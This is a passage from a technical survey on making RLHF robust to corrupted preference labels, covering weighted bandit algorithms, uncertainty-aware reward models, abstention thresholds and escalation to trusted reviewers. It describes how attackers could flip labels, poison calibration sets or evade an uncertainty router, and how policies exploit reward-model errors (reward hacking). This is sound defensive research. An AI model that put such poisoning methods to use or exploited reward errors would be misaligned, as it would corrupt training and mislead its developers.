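With this weight, a flipped label can move the estimate by at most w × u, measured relative to the estimate's own uncertainty. The weight is chosen so that w × u never exceeds α, so C flips can move the estimate by at most αC. Di and colleagues set α to about √d/C, which limits the total shift to about √d, the same order as the error from randomness in the uncorrupted labels. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) devised this weighting for numerical rewards in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*.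 They explain that without it, each corrupted reward can move the estimate by a constant amount, and the regret bound contains a term of order dC√T.

The regret bound follows in a few steps. The regret in a round is at most about √d × u. Over the rounds where the label has full weight, the values of u add up to at most about √(dT), which contributes d√T. In the other rounds w = α/u, so u = wu²/α. The values of wu² add up to at most about d however long the run is, so the values of u add up to d/α, or √d × C. This contributes dC, for a total of order

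d√T + dC.

For votes, both terms are also multiplied by 1/κ, where κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward gaps into probabilities. Di and colleagues prove that, for vote curves in general, no algorithm has a better worst-case bound, apart from logarithmic factors. This factor of 1/κ can be large. With the Bradley-Terry formula, it is about 10 if reward gaps never exceed 2, and about 400 if they can reach 6. A second algorithm removes it from the √T term but not from the corruption term, because an attacker can concentrate flips on one-sided pairs, where the curve is nearly flat. In Bukharin and colleagues' robot simulations, performance also fell most when the clearest pairs were flipped. Di and colleagues' experiments support the method but use synthetic data.

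### When nobody knows C

Setting α requires knowing C, which developers rarely do. Di and colleagues, following He and colleagues, let the designer choose a tolerance C̄ and use it in place of C. If the true C is at most C̄, the regret is of order d√T + dC̄, again multiplied by 1/κ for votes. If C exceeds C̄, the only remaining bound is of order T, which holds for any algorithm.

Setting C̄ to √T does not change the order of the clean regret. Ignoring constants, this tolerates 1,000 flipped labels in a million rounds (0.1%) and 10,000 in 100 million rounds (0.01%). The tolerated share falls as the run gets longer, although a stable group of bad raters would corrupt a constant share.

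He and colleagues prove that better algorithms cannot remove this limit. If an algorithm's worst-case regret on clean feedback is R, an attacker with a budget of order R/d can make its regret grow in proportion to T. For an algorithm that is near-optimal on clean feedback, R is about d√T, so a budget C of order √T is enough. The theorem assumes a strong attacker, who sees the algorithm's choice before deciding whether to corrupt the feedback.

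An attacker can mislead an efficient algorithm by altering relatively few rewards, because the algorithm rarely tries options that look bad. Suppose option 1 succeeds 50% of the time and option 2 succeeds 30% of the time. An algorithm whose regret is 1,000 over a million rounds of clean feedback tries option 2 about 5,000 times. Now suppose option 2 really succeeds 70% of the time, but an attacker turns enough of its successes into failures to make the rate look like 30%. The algorithm sees the same feedback as before, so it again tries option 2 about 5,000 times. The attacker alters 40% of those rewards, or about 2,000, and the algorithm loses about 199,000 in expected reward by choosing option 1 in nearly every other round.

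Designers can get more tolerance for corruption by accepting higher clean regret. Setting C̄ to 31,600 extends the guarantee to flips of up to 3.2% of a million labels, but raises the bound on clean regret from about 1,000d to about 32,600d. For any given level of clean regret, He and colleagues show that no algorithm tolerates corruption of a higher order than their weighted method does. Whether the extra tolerance is worth the higher regret depends on how likely an attack is.

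This guarantee does not meet the definition of graceful degradation, because the bound stays flat up to C̄ and then jumps to the worst possible value. The bound rises in proportion to C only if someone supplies a good upper limit on C in advance.

### Attackers who act before the choice

The attacker in the example needed only 2,000 alterations to keep up the disguise because it altered option 2's reward only when the algorithm chose that option. A weak adversary has to act before seeing the choice, so it would have to alter option 2's reward in 40% of all rounds, or 400,000 times, to keep up the same disguise. For weak adversaries, C counts the largest alteration to any option in each round, even if the algorithm picks another option.

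*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) uses this restriction to handle an unknown C. Its method, COBE, runs several copies of a robust algorithm, each set for a different value of C, starting near √T and doubling from one copy to the next. COBE picks one copy at random in each round. Among the copies above the lowest value, the chance of being picked halves each time the value doubles. The copies set for high values are the most cautious and so lose the most reward when they run, but they run rarely and receive little of the corruption.

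Like Lepski's method for fixed datasets, COBE compares the results of different guesses, in this case the rewards that the copies earn. If a copy with a lower guess earns clearly less per round than one with a higher guess, there is probably more corruption than the lowest guess allows for. COBE then discards the lowest guess and restarts with the rest. In the simpler settings that Wei and colleagues study, COBE achieves regret of order √T + C without knowing C. According to He and colleagues, combining COBE with their weighted method gives regret of order d√T + dC for problems with d features.

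The next table compares the bounds, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Method | When the attacker acts | Is C an input? | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers (Lykouris and colleagues) | Before the choice | No | k^1.5 × C√T, for C of at least 1 |
| BARBAR (Gupta and colleagues) | Before the choice | No | √(kT) + kC |
| COBE with weighted rewards | Before the choice | No | d√T + dC |
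| Weighted rewards (He and colleagues) | After the choice | Yes | d√T + dC |
| Weighted votes (Di and colleagues) | After the choice | Yes | (d√T + dC)/κ |
| Weighted votes with a tolerance C̄ | After the choice | No | (d√T + dC̄)/κ if C ≤ C̄, otherwise T |

COBE's random draw does not protect against an attacker who sees its result, and Di and colleagues note that the method fails against these strong adversaries. A malicious rater normally reads both responses before voting, so the strong adversary is the more realistic model for preference labels, and the limit of about √T applies.

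### Extensions towards language models

Ni and Lai apply the capped weight to sequences of actions and judge a policy by the average of its worst outcomes. Judging by the worst 20% multiplies the clean part of the bound by about 2.2 and the corruption part by 5, because false labels can be concentrated on the outcomes that count. In a small simulation with 6,000 comparisons, 20 of them flipped, the weighted method's average regret was between 2,600 and 2,700 when the environment's dynamics were known. A version that allowed for the same corruption without weights had regret of about 5,400 to 5,500.

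However, a third version that ignored corruption sometimes had lower regret than the robust ones, because it used narrower margins of error. A worst-case guarantee can therefore add more regret in a short run than the attack it guards against. But the narrower margins stopped being valid as the flips increased, and at 80 flips they failed in every trial.

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) considers M sources of labels, such as annotators and reward models. Each source's preference probabilities may differ from the ideal ones by a total of at most ω over T comparisons. The paper gives an algorithm with regret of order √(T/M) + ω and proves that no algorithm can improve on that order. Pooling the labels without weights can lead to regret as high as ω√T. For 10,000 comparisons, four sources and ω = 50, these formulas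 give regret of about 100 and 5,000, respectively.

But a persistent bias uses up such a budget quickly. In the earlier example, compromised raters lowered A's share of the vote from 70% to 56%. A source with that bias differs from the ideal by 0.14 on every comparison, which adds up to 1,400 over 10,000 comparisons. Adding more sources reduces the random error but not this bias.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) work directly on language-model training in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online*. Their DPO-COV method changes the DPO objective to deal with corrupted preferences, the exploitation of reward errors, and a bias towards long answers. They give proofs for the method both with fixed datasets and with labels collected during training, and report that it was effective in experiments.

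### Assumptions that fail for large models

The bounds for weighted votes assume that the reward is exactly linear in features known in advance. A language model's internal features change during training, and its reward model is a neural network. Di and colleagues leave robust algorithms for nonlinear rewards to future work.

In their analysis, He and colleagues treat errors in the linear formula as a form of corruption, so even small errors matter. An error of 0.01 in every round adds up to C = 10,000 over a million rounds, which is ten times √T, even if no one tampers with the feedback.

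The bound also weakens as the number of features grows. With 4,096 features and a million comparisons, d√T is about 4.1 million. If the regret per round is at most about 1, total regret can't exceed about T, so the bound is uninformative until T passes d², or about 17 million comparisons. The factor 1/κ raises that number further. Di and colleagues also assume that the algorithm can find the best pair among all possible responses. If it checks every pair, the computation grows with the square of the number of candidates, so a language-model developer could search only a small sample.

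The weighting rule might still carry over to neural reward models, since it needs only one number for each pair, the uncertainty u. Developers can calculate u with a formula for a linear model, but they have to estimate it for a neural one. If the estimate is too low for an unfamiliar pair, a false label on that pair gets too much weight.

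## The case for reward models that report uncertainty and training that can abstain

A wrong score does the most harm when training treats it as certain. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. A prompt asks for a brief and practical tip, and the policy writes four responses. The reward model scores a short, useful response 8 and a long one with bold type and repeated buzzwords 20. Its training data contained few responses like the long one.

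Many developers train with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response. Here the average is 9, so the padded response gets an advantage of +1.66 and the good one gets −0.15, and training makes padding more common and the good answer rarer. If the padded response had scored below 16, the good one would have been above average.

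This can happen even if no rater makes a mistake. Robust learning rules limit the influence of labels, but nobody labelled the padded response, so the reward model had to extrapolate. Suppose it gave a range with each score, such as 7 to 9 for the good response and 5 to 23 for the padded one. Training could then discount the padded response's score of 20, whether the error came from too few labels, conflicting labels or an unfamiliar style. The check would run automatically on every response, just before a bad score could change the policy. The ranges would also supply the uncertainty u that the weighting rule for online feedback needs.

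### Disagreement and ignorance

A reward model can be unsure because raters really are divided, or because it has seen too few similar cases. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. Suppose several reward models all fit the data, and each predicts the probability p that a rater will choose A over B. The variance of the vote then splits into two parts:

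total variance = variance of p across models + average of p(1 − p).

If every model predicts 50%, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.25. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the first part is 0.16 and the second is 0.09. The average prediction and the total are the same in both cases, but more labels would help much only in the second case.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, uses the vote formula to account for all disagreement among raters. If raters are evenly split, equal scores are correct, and any remaining doubt about the scores comes from the model's ignorance. Other designs track both disagreement and ignorance. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024), each model outputs a distribution of scores to represent disagreement, and the differences between several such models represent ignorance. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for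 Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the reward for both, using an ensemble of models and three simulated annotators. But discounting for disagreement weakens the feedback on contested subjects, however many labels developers collect.

The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a system that recognises emotions in photographs. Ambiguous faces scored high on the aleatoric measure and unfamiliar images scored high on the epistemic one, a difference that a single score could not have captured. However, the epistemic measure also correlated with disagreement between human annotators, at 0.59 compared with 0.66 for the aleatoric measure. A high epistemic score may therefore reflect disagreement among people rather than the model's ignorance.

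### Three ways to measure doubt

The most common method is to train an ensemble of reward models that differ in their random starting values, and sometimes in their data, and to use the standard deviation of their scores as the measure of uncertainty. To save computation, developers can keep one language model fixed and train several small scoring heads on top of it. *RewardUQ* keeps the heads different by adding a term to the training objective that holds each one near its own starting point. A second term centres the scores on zero. Without it, a head that added ten to every score would predict the same preferences as the others but would still increase the standard deviation.

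A small ensemble of reward models gives only a rough estimate of uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical error in the estimated variance at about 71% for an ensemble of five. Ensembles also miss mistakes that all their members share, because those mistakes don't make the members' scores differ.

The second method measures how far a response is from the training data. It uses one reward model with a linear last layer. Its formula for u is nearly the same as in the bandit algorithms, but it uses the features of one response instead of the difference between two. Suppose u starts at 1 for one unit of any feature, and 99 comparisons are then added to the training data, each between two responses that differ only by one unit of the same feature. Then u falls to 0.1 for a response with one unit of that feature but stays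 at 1 for a response with one unit of an untested feature. The simplified version in *RewardUQ* leaves the labels out of the formula, so an attacker can't change u by flipping them, but a comparison with a false label lowers u as much as one with an honest label.

Conformal prediction, the third method, sets the width of an interval from past errors. Developers hold back 99 rated responses and measure how far the reward model's score was from each rating. For 90% coverage, they take the 90th smallest of these errors. If that is 1.2 points, each new score gets an interval of ±1.2. When a new response comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the combined errors, so the interval contains the rating at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor reward model, though its intervals will be wide.

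The guarantee holds only on average across responses. Intervals that contain the true score for all of the easiest 80% of responses but only half of the hardest 20% still have 90% coverage. The basic method also gives every response an interval of the same width, so it can't show that the padded response's score is more uncertain than the good one's.

*RewardUQ* compared two kinds of ensemble, the distance formula, and a method that randomly switches off parts of the network. The distance formula did best in most settings, but an ensemble of small heads beat it when the reward models were trained on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model had a larger effect than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model fixed improved considerably when that model had already been tuned to score responses. *RewardUQ* did not train any policies, so it can't show which measure best prevents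 a policy from exploiting errors.

### Penalties, weights and abstention

Training can account for this uncertainty by subtracting k standard deviations from the ensemble's mean score. With k = 1, a response with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3 scores 3, while one with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 4.5. This reduces the policy's incentive to produce responses with high mean scores on which the reward models disagree.

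Much of the work on ensembles subtracts a multiple of the variance instead, so that doubling the spread quadruples the penalty. Hahami and colleagues derive this version by imagining an adversary who chooses the true scores but pays a cost for moving them away from what the reward models suggest. If the cost has the same strength τ as the KL penalty on the policy, the worst case for the policy is an effective score of

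−τ ln(average of e^(−r/τ)).

For a normal distribution, this equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. As τ grows, the formula approaches the plain mean, and as τ shrinks, it approaches the lowest score in the ensemble, which is another common rule.

The shortcut for normal distributions can be very inaccurate. Suppose eight reward models score a response 10 and two score it 2. At τ = 10, the exact formula and the shortcut both give about 7.8. At τ = 0.5, the exact formula gives 2.8 but the shortcut gives −3.0, which is lower than any of the ten scores. The mathematics also doesn't require pessimism. If developers average over the plausible scores without an adversary, the same derivation adds the variance term to the mean, which makes uncertain responses more attractive.

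A penalty pushes the policy away from every doubtful response, including excellent ones in an unusual style. Giving doubtful responses a smaller weight shrinks the update, whether it would encourage or discourage them, and abstaining sets that weight to zero.

Whether to abstain depends on what errors and skipped cases cost. Let p be the probability that a judgement is right, L the cost of using a wrong one, and c the cost of skipping a case. Using the judgement has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, so training should use it when

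p > 1 − c/L.

If an error is five times as harmful as a skipped case, training should use only judgements that are at least 80% likely to be right. The likelier side of a comparison is right at least half the time, so skipping can help only when an error is more than twice as harmful as a skip. If a wrong label moves the policy as far backwards as a right one moves it forwards, an error is just twice as harmful as a skip, and any label more likely to be right than wrong is worth using, perhaps at a reduced weight. Abstention makes sense where errors do disproportionate harm, for instance where the policy would learn to repeat an overrated response.

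The rule can also be stated in terms of rewards. If a right judgement gains 1, a skip gains 0 and a wrong judgement loses λ, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ). In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), Bottman and Oblomkov trace this threshold to a 1970 result by C. K. Chow. All these thresholds work only if p is accurate. If judgements with a stated probability of 90% are right only 70% of the time, a pipeline with an 80% threshold will use many that it should skip.

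### UARM

Pan and colleagues' method, UARM, combines calibrated intervals with weights. Its reward model learns from numerical ratings instead of votes and outputs a series of quantiles, such as the values that 10%, 20% and 30% of plausible ratings fall below. For the 90% quantile, an output one point too low adds 0.9 to the training loss and an output one point too high adds 0.1, so the average loss is lowest at the value that 90% of ratings fall below. The median serves as the score, and wide gaps between neighbouring quantiles show that the model is unsure.

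Pan and colleagues hold back a fifth of the training data for calibration. For each held-back response, UARM counts how many neighbouring gaps between quantiles are needed to cover the actual rating, always taking the narrowest run of a given length. Suppose there are ten gaps, and a run of nine is enough to cover 90% of these ratings. The interval for each new response is then its own narrowest run of nine gaps, so the widths can differ between responses.

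UARM next turns each width into a noise variance N by dividing it by 1.64 and squaring the result. (For a normal distribution this gives four times the true variance, so it errs towards caution.) It subtracts the group's average N from the variance of the scores, and calls what remains the signal variance S. The new advantage is

S/(S + N) × (score − group average)/√S.

In the opening example, the variance of the four scores is about 44. Suppose the padded response's interval is 18 points wide and the others are 2 points wide. Then S is about 13, and the padded response gets a tenth of the full weight. Its advantage falls from +1.66 to +0.30. If its interval were wider than about 22 points, S would drop to nearly zero and UARM would in effect skip the whole group.

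But UARM still compares the good response with the ordinary average of 9, which includes the inflated 20, so the good response's advantage stays negative and even falls from −0.15 to −0.25. The weights limit how much the policy learns from the padded response, but its score still raises the average that the other responses are compared with.

To test the intervals, Pan and colleagues ranked the test responses by uncertainty and measured how well each method predicted ratings for the half it was most confident about. The figures below are R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

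| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Ensemble | Best earlier method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.632 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.881 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

UARM came first on all three datasets, by a small margin on the first two. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which rates how severe a harm is, its mean squared error was 0.013, compared with 0.042 for the next best method. These figures reflect both how well a method predicts ratings and how well it chooses which predictions to trust, and they come entirely from fixed datasets. Pan and colleagues say in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking (the exploitation of errors in the reward model), but their experiments do not train a policy with it, and they leave fuller tests of that kind to future work.

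### Doubt about the direction of an update

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, focus on the sign of the advantage, because it determines whether training makes a response more or less likely. They ask how far the weights in the reward model's last layer would have to move to reverse the sign. For a response with advantage A, the distance is

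Δ = |A| / (distance of the response's features from the group's average features).

The sign of the advantage can therefore be fragile for a response that is far above average but has very unusual features. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is a tolerance that it resets for each batch. A response with Δ = 2ε gets half its normal update, and one with Δ = ε gets none. When Δ is less than ε, the factor is negative and the update reverses.

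Reversing an advantage's sign can repair the damage that UARM leaves. SignCert-PO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the padded response starts with an advantage of +11 and the good one with −1. Suppose their features are 8 units and 1 unit from the average, and ε is 1.2. The padded response's advantage then falls to +1.4, and the good response's rises to +0.2. The rule would also turn a slightly bad response's advantage positive if its numbers were similar, so it helps only if fragile signs are often wrong.

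The experiments used a large "gold" model in place of the true preferences, both to label the training comparisons and to evaluate the trained policies. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the gold model rated the policy's response above a human-written one.

| Task and policy | Before this training | Ordinary training | Ensemble with variance penalty | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
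| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

The ensemble penalty did worse than no protection in all four summarization tests. Its three reward models were smaller to keep the total size equal, but using larger ones did not help with Pythia 1B. SignCert-PO beat ordinary training in five of six settings, with almost no extra computation. The exception was Qwen2.5 1.5B on summarization, where it brought no improvement and another method reached 78.3%.

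Two features of the set-up make all the defences look better than they otherwise would. The gold model supplied every label, so nobody tampered with the feedback, and the only errors came from the reward model's limits. Ono and colleagues also used the gold model's scores to choose the settings for each method, and a developer with compromised feedback has no gold model to use. SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty, since the policy's quality collapsed when that penalty was very small.

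### Weighting labels by the answers they compare

Calibration can also set the weight of each comparison before any reward model exists. In *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a comparison between two unreliable answers carries little information, however sure the rater is. The main version of their method samples several answers to the same prompt and treats an answer as more reliable if it recurs often or resembles the most frequent one. Calibration then sets thresholds for two sets of answers, with 50% and 80% coverage, and a pair's weight in training depends on which sets its two answers belong to.

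Across three language models, three datasets and two training methods, this approach raised the average score from an AI judge by between 0.31 and 1.62 points out of 100. When comparing summaries, the judge preferred the weighted policy to one trained with ordinary DPO 56% to 64% of the time. The gains are consistent but small, and the labels came from AI raters and were not deliberately corrupted. Each calibration set contained only 100 samples, so actual coverage could easily differ from the nominal 80% by four percentage points. Consistency among a model's answers is also an imperfect guide to quality, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer.

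### When calibration fails

The conformal guarantee holds only if new responses come from the same source as the calibration set, but training changes the policy that writes them. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and an interval initially covers 90% of them. If the policy moves to responses on which typical errors are twice as large, the same interval covers only 59%. Even 59% is optimistic, because training favours responses that the reward model overrates. In Ono and colleagues' experiments, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50%, the level of guessing, as ordinary training moved the policy away from its starting point. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that UARM's intervals may become unreliable under a severe shift of this kind. Developers could recalibrate on recent responses, but they would need new ratings that they can trust.

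The labels in the calibration set must also be accurate. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) notes that calibration on noisy labels guarantees coverage of other noisy labels but not of the true ones. Random noise tends to make the intervals too wide. If raters' random errors are as large as the reward model's errors, an interval meant to cover 90% of true values covers about 98%. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) describes this effect, in which the intervals still cover the true values but become very large. A training pipeline that relies on these intervals would then discount good feedback.

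Developers can correct for random noise if they know how much there is. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) recovers the threshold that clean labels would have given, without using any clean labels, when the noise level is known. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) uses a similar correction where the noise distribution is known because the system adds the noise. But a developer who suspects sabotage seldom knows the amount of noise or its pattern.

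Consistent bias is worse, because it leaves the intervals narrow, and more labels with the same bias make the reward model more confident in the wrong score. Suppose compromised raters add two points to every padded answer, both in the training data and in the calibration set. The reward model learns the bonus, so its scores match the held-out ratings as well as before. If its errors have a standard deviation of one point, a 90% interval covers the true quality of a padded answer only 36% of the time, but coverage measured on held-out ratings is still 90%.

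An attacker who can alter only the calibration set can instead make every interval so wide that training discounts or skips nearly everything. With 99 responses and 90% coverage, the width is the 90th smallest error. Ten absurd ratings are enough to make that error as large as the attacker likes, so the breakdown point is about 10%. Making the intervals too narrow is much harder. If the attacker makes ten ratings match the reward model's scores exactly, coverage falls only from 90% to about 89%.

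### Policies that learn to say "I don't know"

When a pipeline abstains, it leaves one case out of training, but the finished model still answers users. Developers can also train the model itself to decline questions. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Under this reward, the model does best by answering when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), the same threshold as for a pipeline. Instructions alone had little effect in the paper's tests. Eleven leading models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even when the prompt set the penalty for an error at 100.

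Training changed how a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, it gave wrong answers about 15% of the time. With a penalty of λ = 1, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 10% of easy puzzles and 60% of hard ones. On harder mathematics problems, a larger model's errors fell from 11.4% to 2.75% as λ rose from 0 to 10, but it declined to answer about a third of the questions.

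Too large a penalty made the policy stop answering. With λ = 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 of training, then recovered to 10% by step 300. With λ = 20, it ended up abstaining on everything. The threshold at λ = 20 is about 95%, so a policy that is right 80% of the time loses 3.2 points on average by answering and nothing by abstaining. If it stops answering before its accuracy passes the threshold, it produces no more answers to learn from.

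Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between learning to avoid the task and getting better at it. Their small model initially solved 70% of the grade-school mathematics problems it attempted, so the break-even penalty was 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. In a run with a penalty of about 2.9, the model kept answering, probably because it improved in time, but in both runs with a penalty of about 9 it collapsed into abstention. The order of training also matters. In a logic task with similar incentives, they first rewarded only answers with valid proofs, then switched to rewards that made attempts less attractive. The model kept making honest attempts on 78% to 82% of the relevant problems, compared with 20% to 47% when it trained under the final rewards from the start.

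An abstaining pipeline could get stuck in a similar way. If it skips all unfamiliar responses and collects no labels on them, the reward model stays uncertain about those responses and the pipeline keeps skipping them. To break the cycle, the pipeline has to send some skipped responses to a reviewer who can judge them.

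## The case for sending doubtful cases to trusted reviewers

Robust learning rules and uncertainty estimates use the feedback developers already have. If that feedback supports two incompatible answers equally well, no calculation on it can show which is right, and skipping the case leaves the question open. A trusted reviewer can settle it with a judgement that doesn't depend on the suspect feedback. Trusted reviewers cost more per case than ordinary raters, but a pipeline may need very few of their judgements.

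A majority can be wrong even when nobody is lying. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) cites a finding that over 60% of respondents confidently agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. More votes from the same population wouldn't correct the answer, but one person who checked an atlas could.

### A short list of answers

Suppose 100 raters score a response out of ten. Fifty scores cluster around 7, fifty cluster around 3, and one of the groups is dishonest. The groups are symmetric, so no rule can identify the honest one from the scores alone. But a rule can report both 7 and 3 as possible answers, and one score from a trusted reviewer then decides between them.

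Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) developed this idea into a theory in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. Let α = 1 − ε be the share of honest data. A problem is list-decodable if an efficient method can return a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. They showed that this is possible for a wide range of problems, even when α is far below one half. False data that resemble the honest data can't move the answer far, and false data that look very different form a separate cluster, which adds another answer to the list. The list stays short because only a few clusters can be as large as the honest one. If α is 20%, for example, at most five separate groups can each hold 20% of the data.

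In the semi-verified model, the method also receives a few verified points, which are known to come from the honest process. Choosing among m candidates takes on the order of log m of these points. For example, suppose the list contains eight reward models. Developers find a comparison on which four models score response A higher and four score response B higher, then ask a trusted reviewer which response is better. If they can keep finding comparisons that split the list evenly, each answer removes half of the remaining models, so three answers are enough to narrow eight models to one, and ten are enough for 1,000.

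This assumes that the reviewer is always right. If reviewers are right only 80% of the time, developers can collect 15 judgements at each step and follow the majority. For the list of 1,000, this raises the total from 10 to 150 judgements. If the reviewers err independently, the chance of any wrong step stays below 5%.

### What the theory needs in return

The best answer on a short list may still be some way from the truth. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) notes that the error in semi-verified learning typically depends on α but doesn't shrink as the number of clean samples grows. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show that a longer list can fix this. To estimate the centre of normally distributed data to within η standard deviations, the list needs about

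e^(ln²(1/α)/η²)

candidates, up to a constant in the exponent, however many dimensions the data have. They also prove that no method can manage with a list of a lower order.

If α is 25% and η is 0.5, this gives about 2,200 candidates, and about 31 trusted points are enough to choose among them. With 4,096 dimensions, estimating the centre from trusted points alone would take about 16,000 of them. These figures leave out constants, but the method does save trusted data. However, its efficient version needs about 10⁹⁵⁰ untrusted points by the same rough count, so nobody could run it at this size.

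*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) studies raters who each judge a random subset of items as good or bad. With two items, there are four possible pairs of answers, and each gets 25% of the votes on average. If 30% of raters are honest and accurate, the right pair gets at least 30%, so at least one of the other three must get less than 25%. Developers can rule that pair out without knowing who is honest. Doing this for every two items leaves only a few substantially different ways to label the whole set. Developers can then find a labelling that is nearly all correct by verifying a fixed number of items, however large the set is. In the simplest case, the votes show only that all the items have the same label, and verifying one item shows whether they are all good or all bad.

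Each extra item per rater halves the share of raters who must be honest for this method to work. If each rater judges ten items, just over 1 in 1,024 must be honest, or 1 in 357 if honest raters make random errors 10% of the time. But the total number of raters has to grow roughly as nʳ, where n is the number of items and r is the number each rater judges. For 1,000 items, that is about a million raters if each judges two items and 10³⁰ if each judges ten.

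Zeng and Shen need far fewer votes because they use the trusted reviewer to remove bad raters. Suppose 20% of raters are honest and always right. If more than 80% of raters agree on an item, at least one of them is honest, so their answer is right. If 80% or fewer agree, developers ask the trusted reviewer and drop everyone who answered wrongly. This removes at least a fifth of the remaining raters, whichever side was wrong. After five such questions, at most a third of the original raters are left, and most of them are honest. The number of trusted judgements doesn't depend on how many items need labels, and a version of the method works with pairwise comparisons.

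The proof holds only if honest raters make errors at a rate below one sixteenth of their share of the pool, a limit of 1.25% here. Agreement rates in the summarisation project imply that honest raters get about 17% of pairs wrong, so the guarantee doesn't cover ordinary preference labels. The theory strongly supports the idea that a little trusted information can settle a large ambiguity, but developers couldn't apply these algorithms to a language model as they stand.

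### Asking a stronger judge during training

Developers usually send individual cases to a reviewer instead of having the reviewer choose among whole models. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built this step into training in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Their reward model compares two responses and predicts which is better. It also calculates an uncertainty score, which is higher for pairs less like its training data. Training uses the reward model's prediction unless the score exceeds a threshold, in which case the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, a large language model that reasons at length before it picks a response or declares a tie. The method deliberately ignores disagreement among raters when deciding which pairs to send, because a better judge can do little to resolve it.

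The policy writes four responses to each prompt, and each response's advantage is its average lead over the other three, so the pipeline can mix leads from the two sources. A clear verdict from the judge counts as a large lead, and a tie counts as zero.

Xu and colleagues tested the router on two benchmarks of response pairs with known answers. The table gives the percentage that it ranked correctly.

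| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
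| RM-Bench | All | 88.1 | 88.1 |

On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain quarter of pairs to the judge achieved two thirds of the gain from sending every pair. The judge takes longer on uncertain pairs, but choosing them still gave higher accuracy than random selection in the same time. In about 540 seconds, the router sent 24.1% of pairs to the judge and reached 90.6% accuracy, while random selection sent 42.5% and reached 89.1%.

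RM-Bench has easy, normal and hard subsets, and the hard one tests whether a model can recognise better content when the worse response has the more appealing style. The reward model alone got 44.9% of the hard pairs right, which is worse than guessing. Sending 44.1% of all pairs to the judge raised accuracy on the hard subset to 65.3%, but the judge alone reached 78.9%. The router achieved 60% of the possible gain on hard pairs, compared with 77% on normal pairs and 94% on easy ones. The missing 13.6 points come from pairs that the router did not escalate because the reward model's uncertainty was below the threshold, even though its ranking was often wrong. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these errors, but it would also send the judge many more pairs that the reward model had already ranked correctly.

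An attacker could exploit this by supplying many false labels on one type of response. The reward model would be confidently wrong about those responses, so the router would seldom send them to the judge. Xu and colleagues did not test the router on deliberately corrupted labels.

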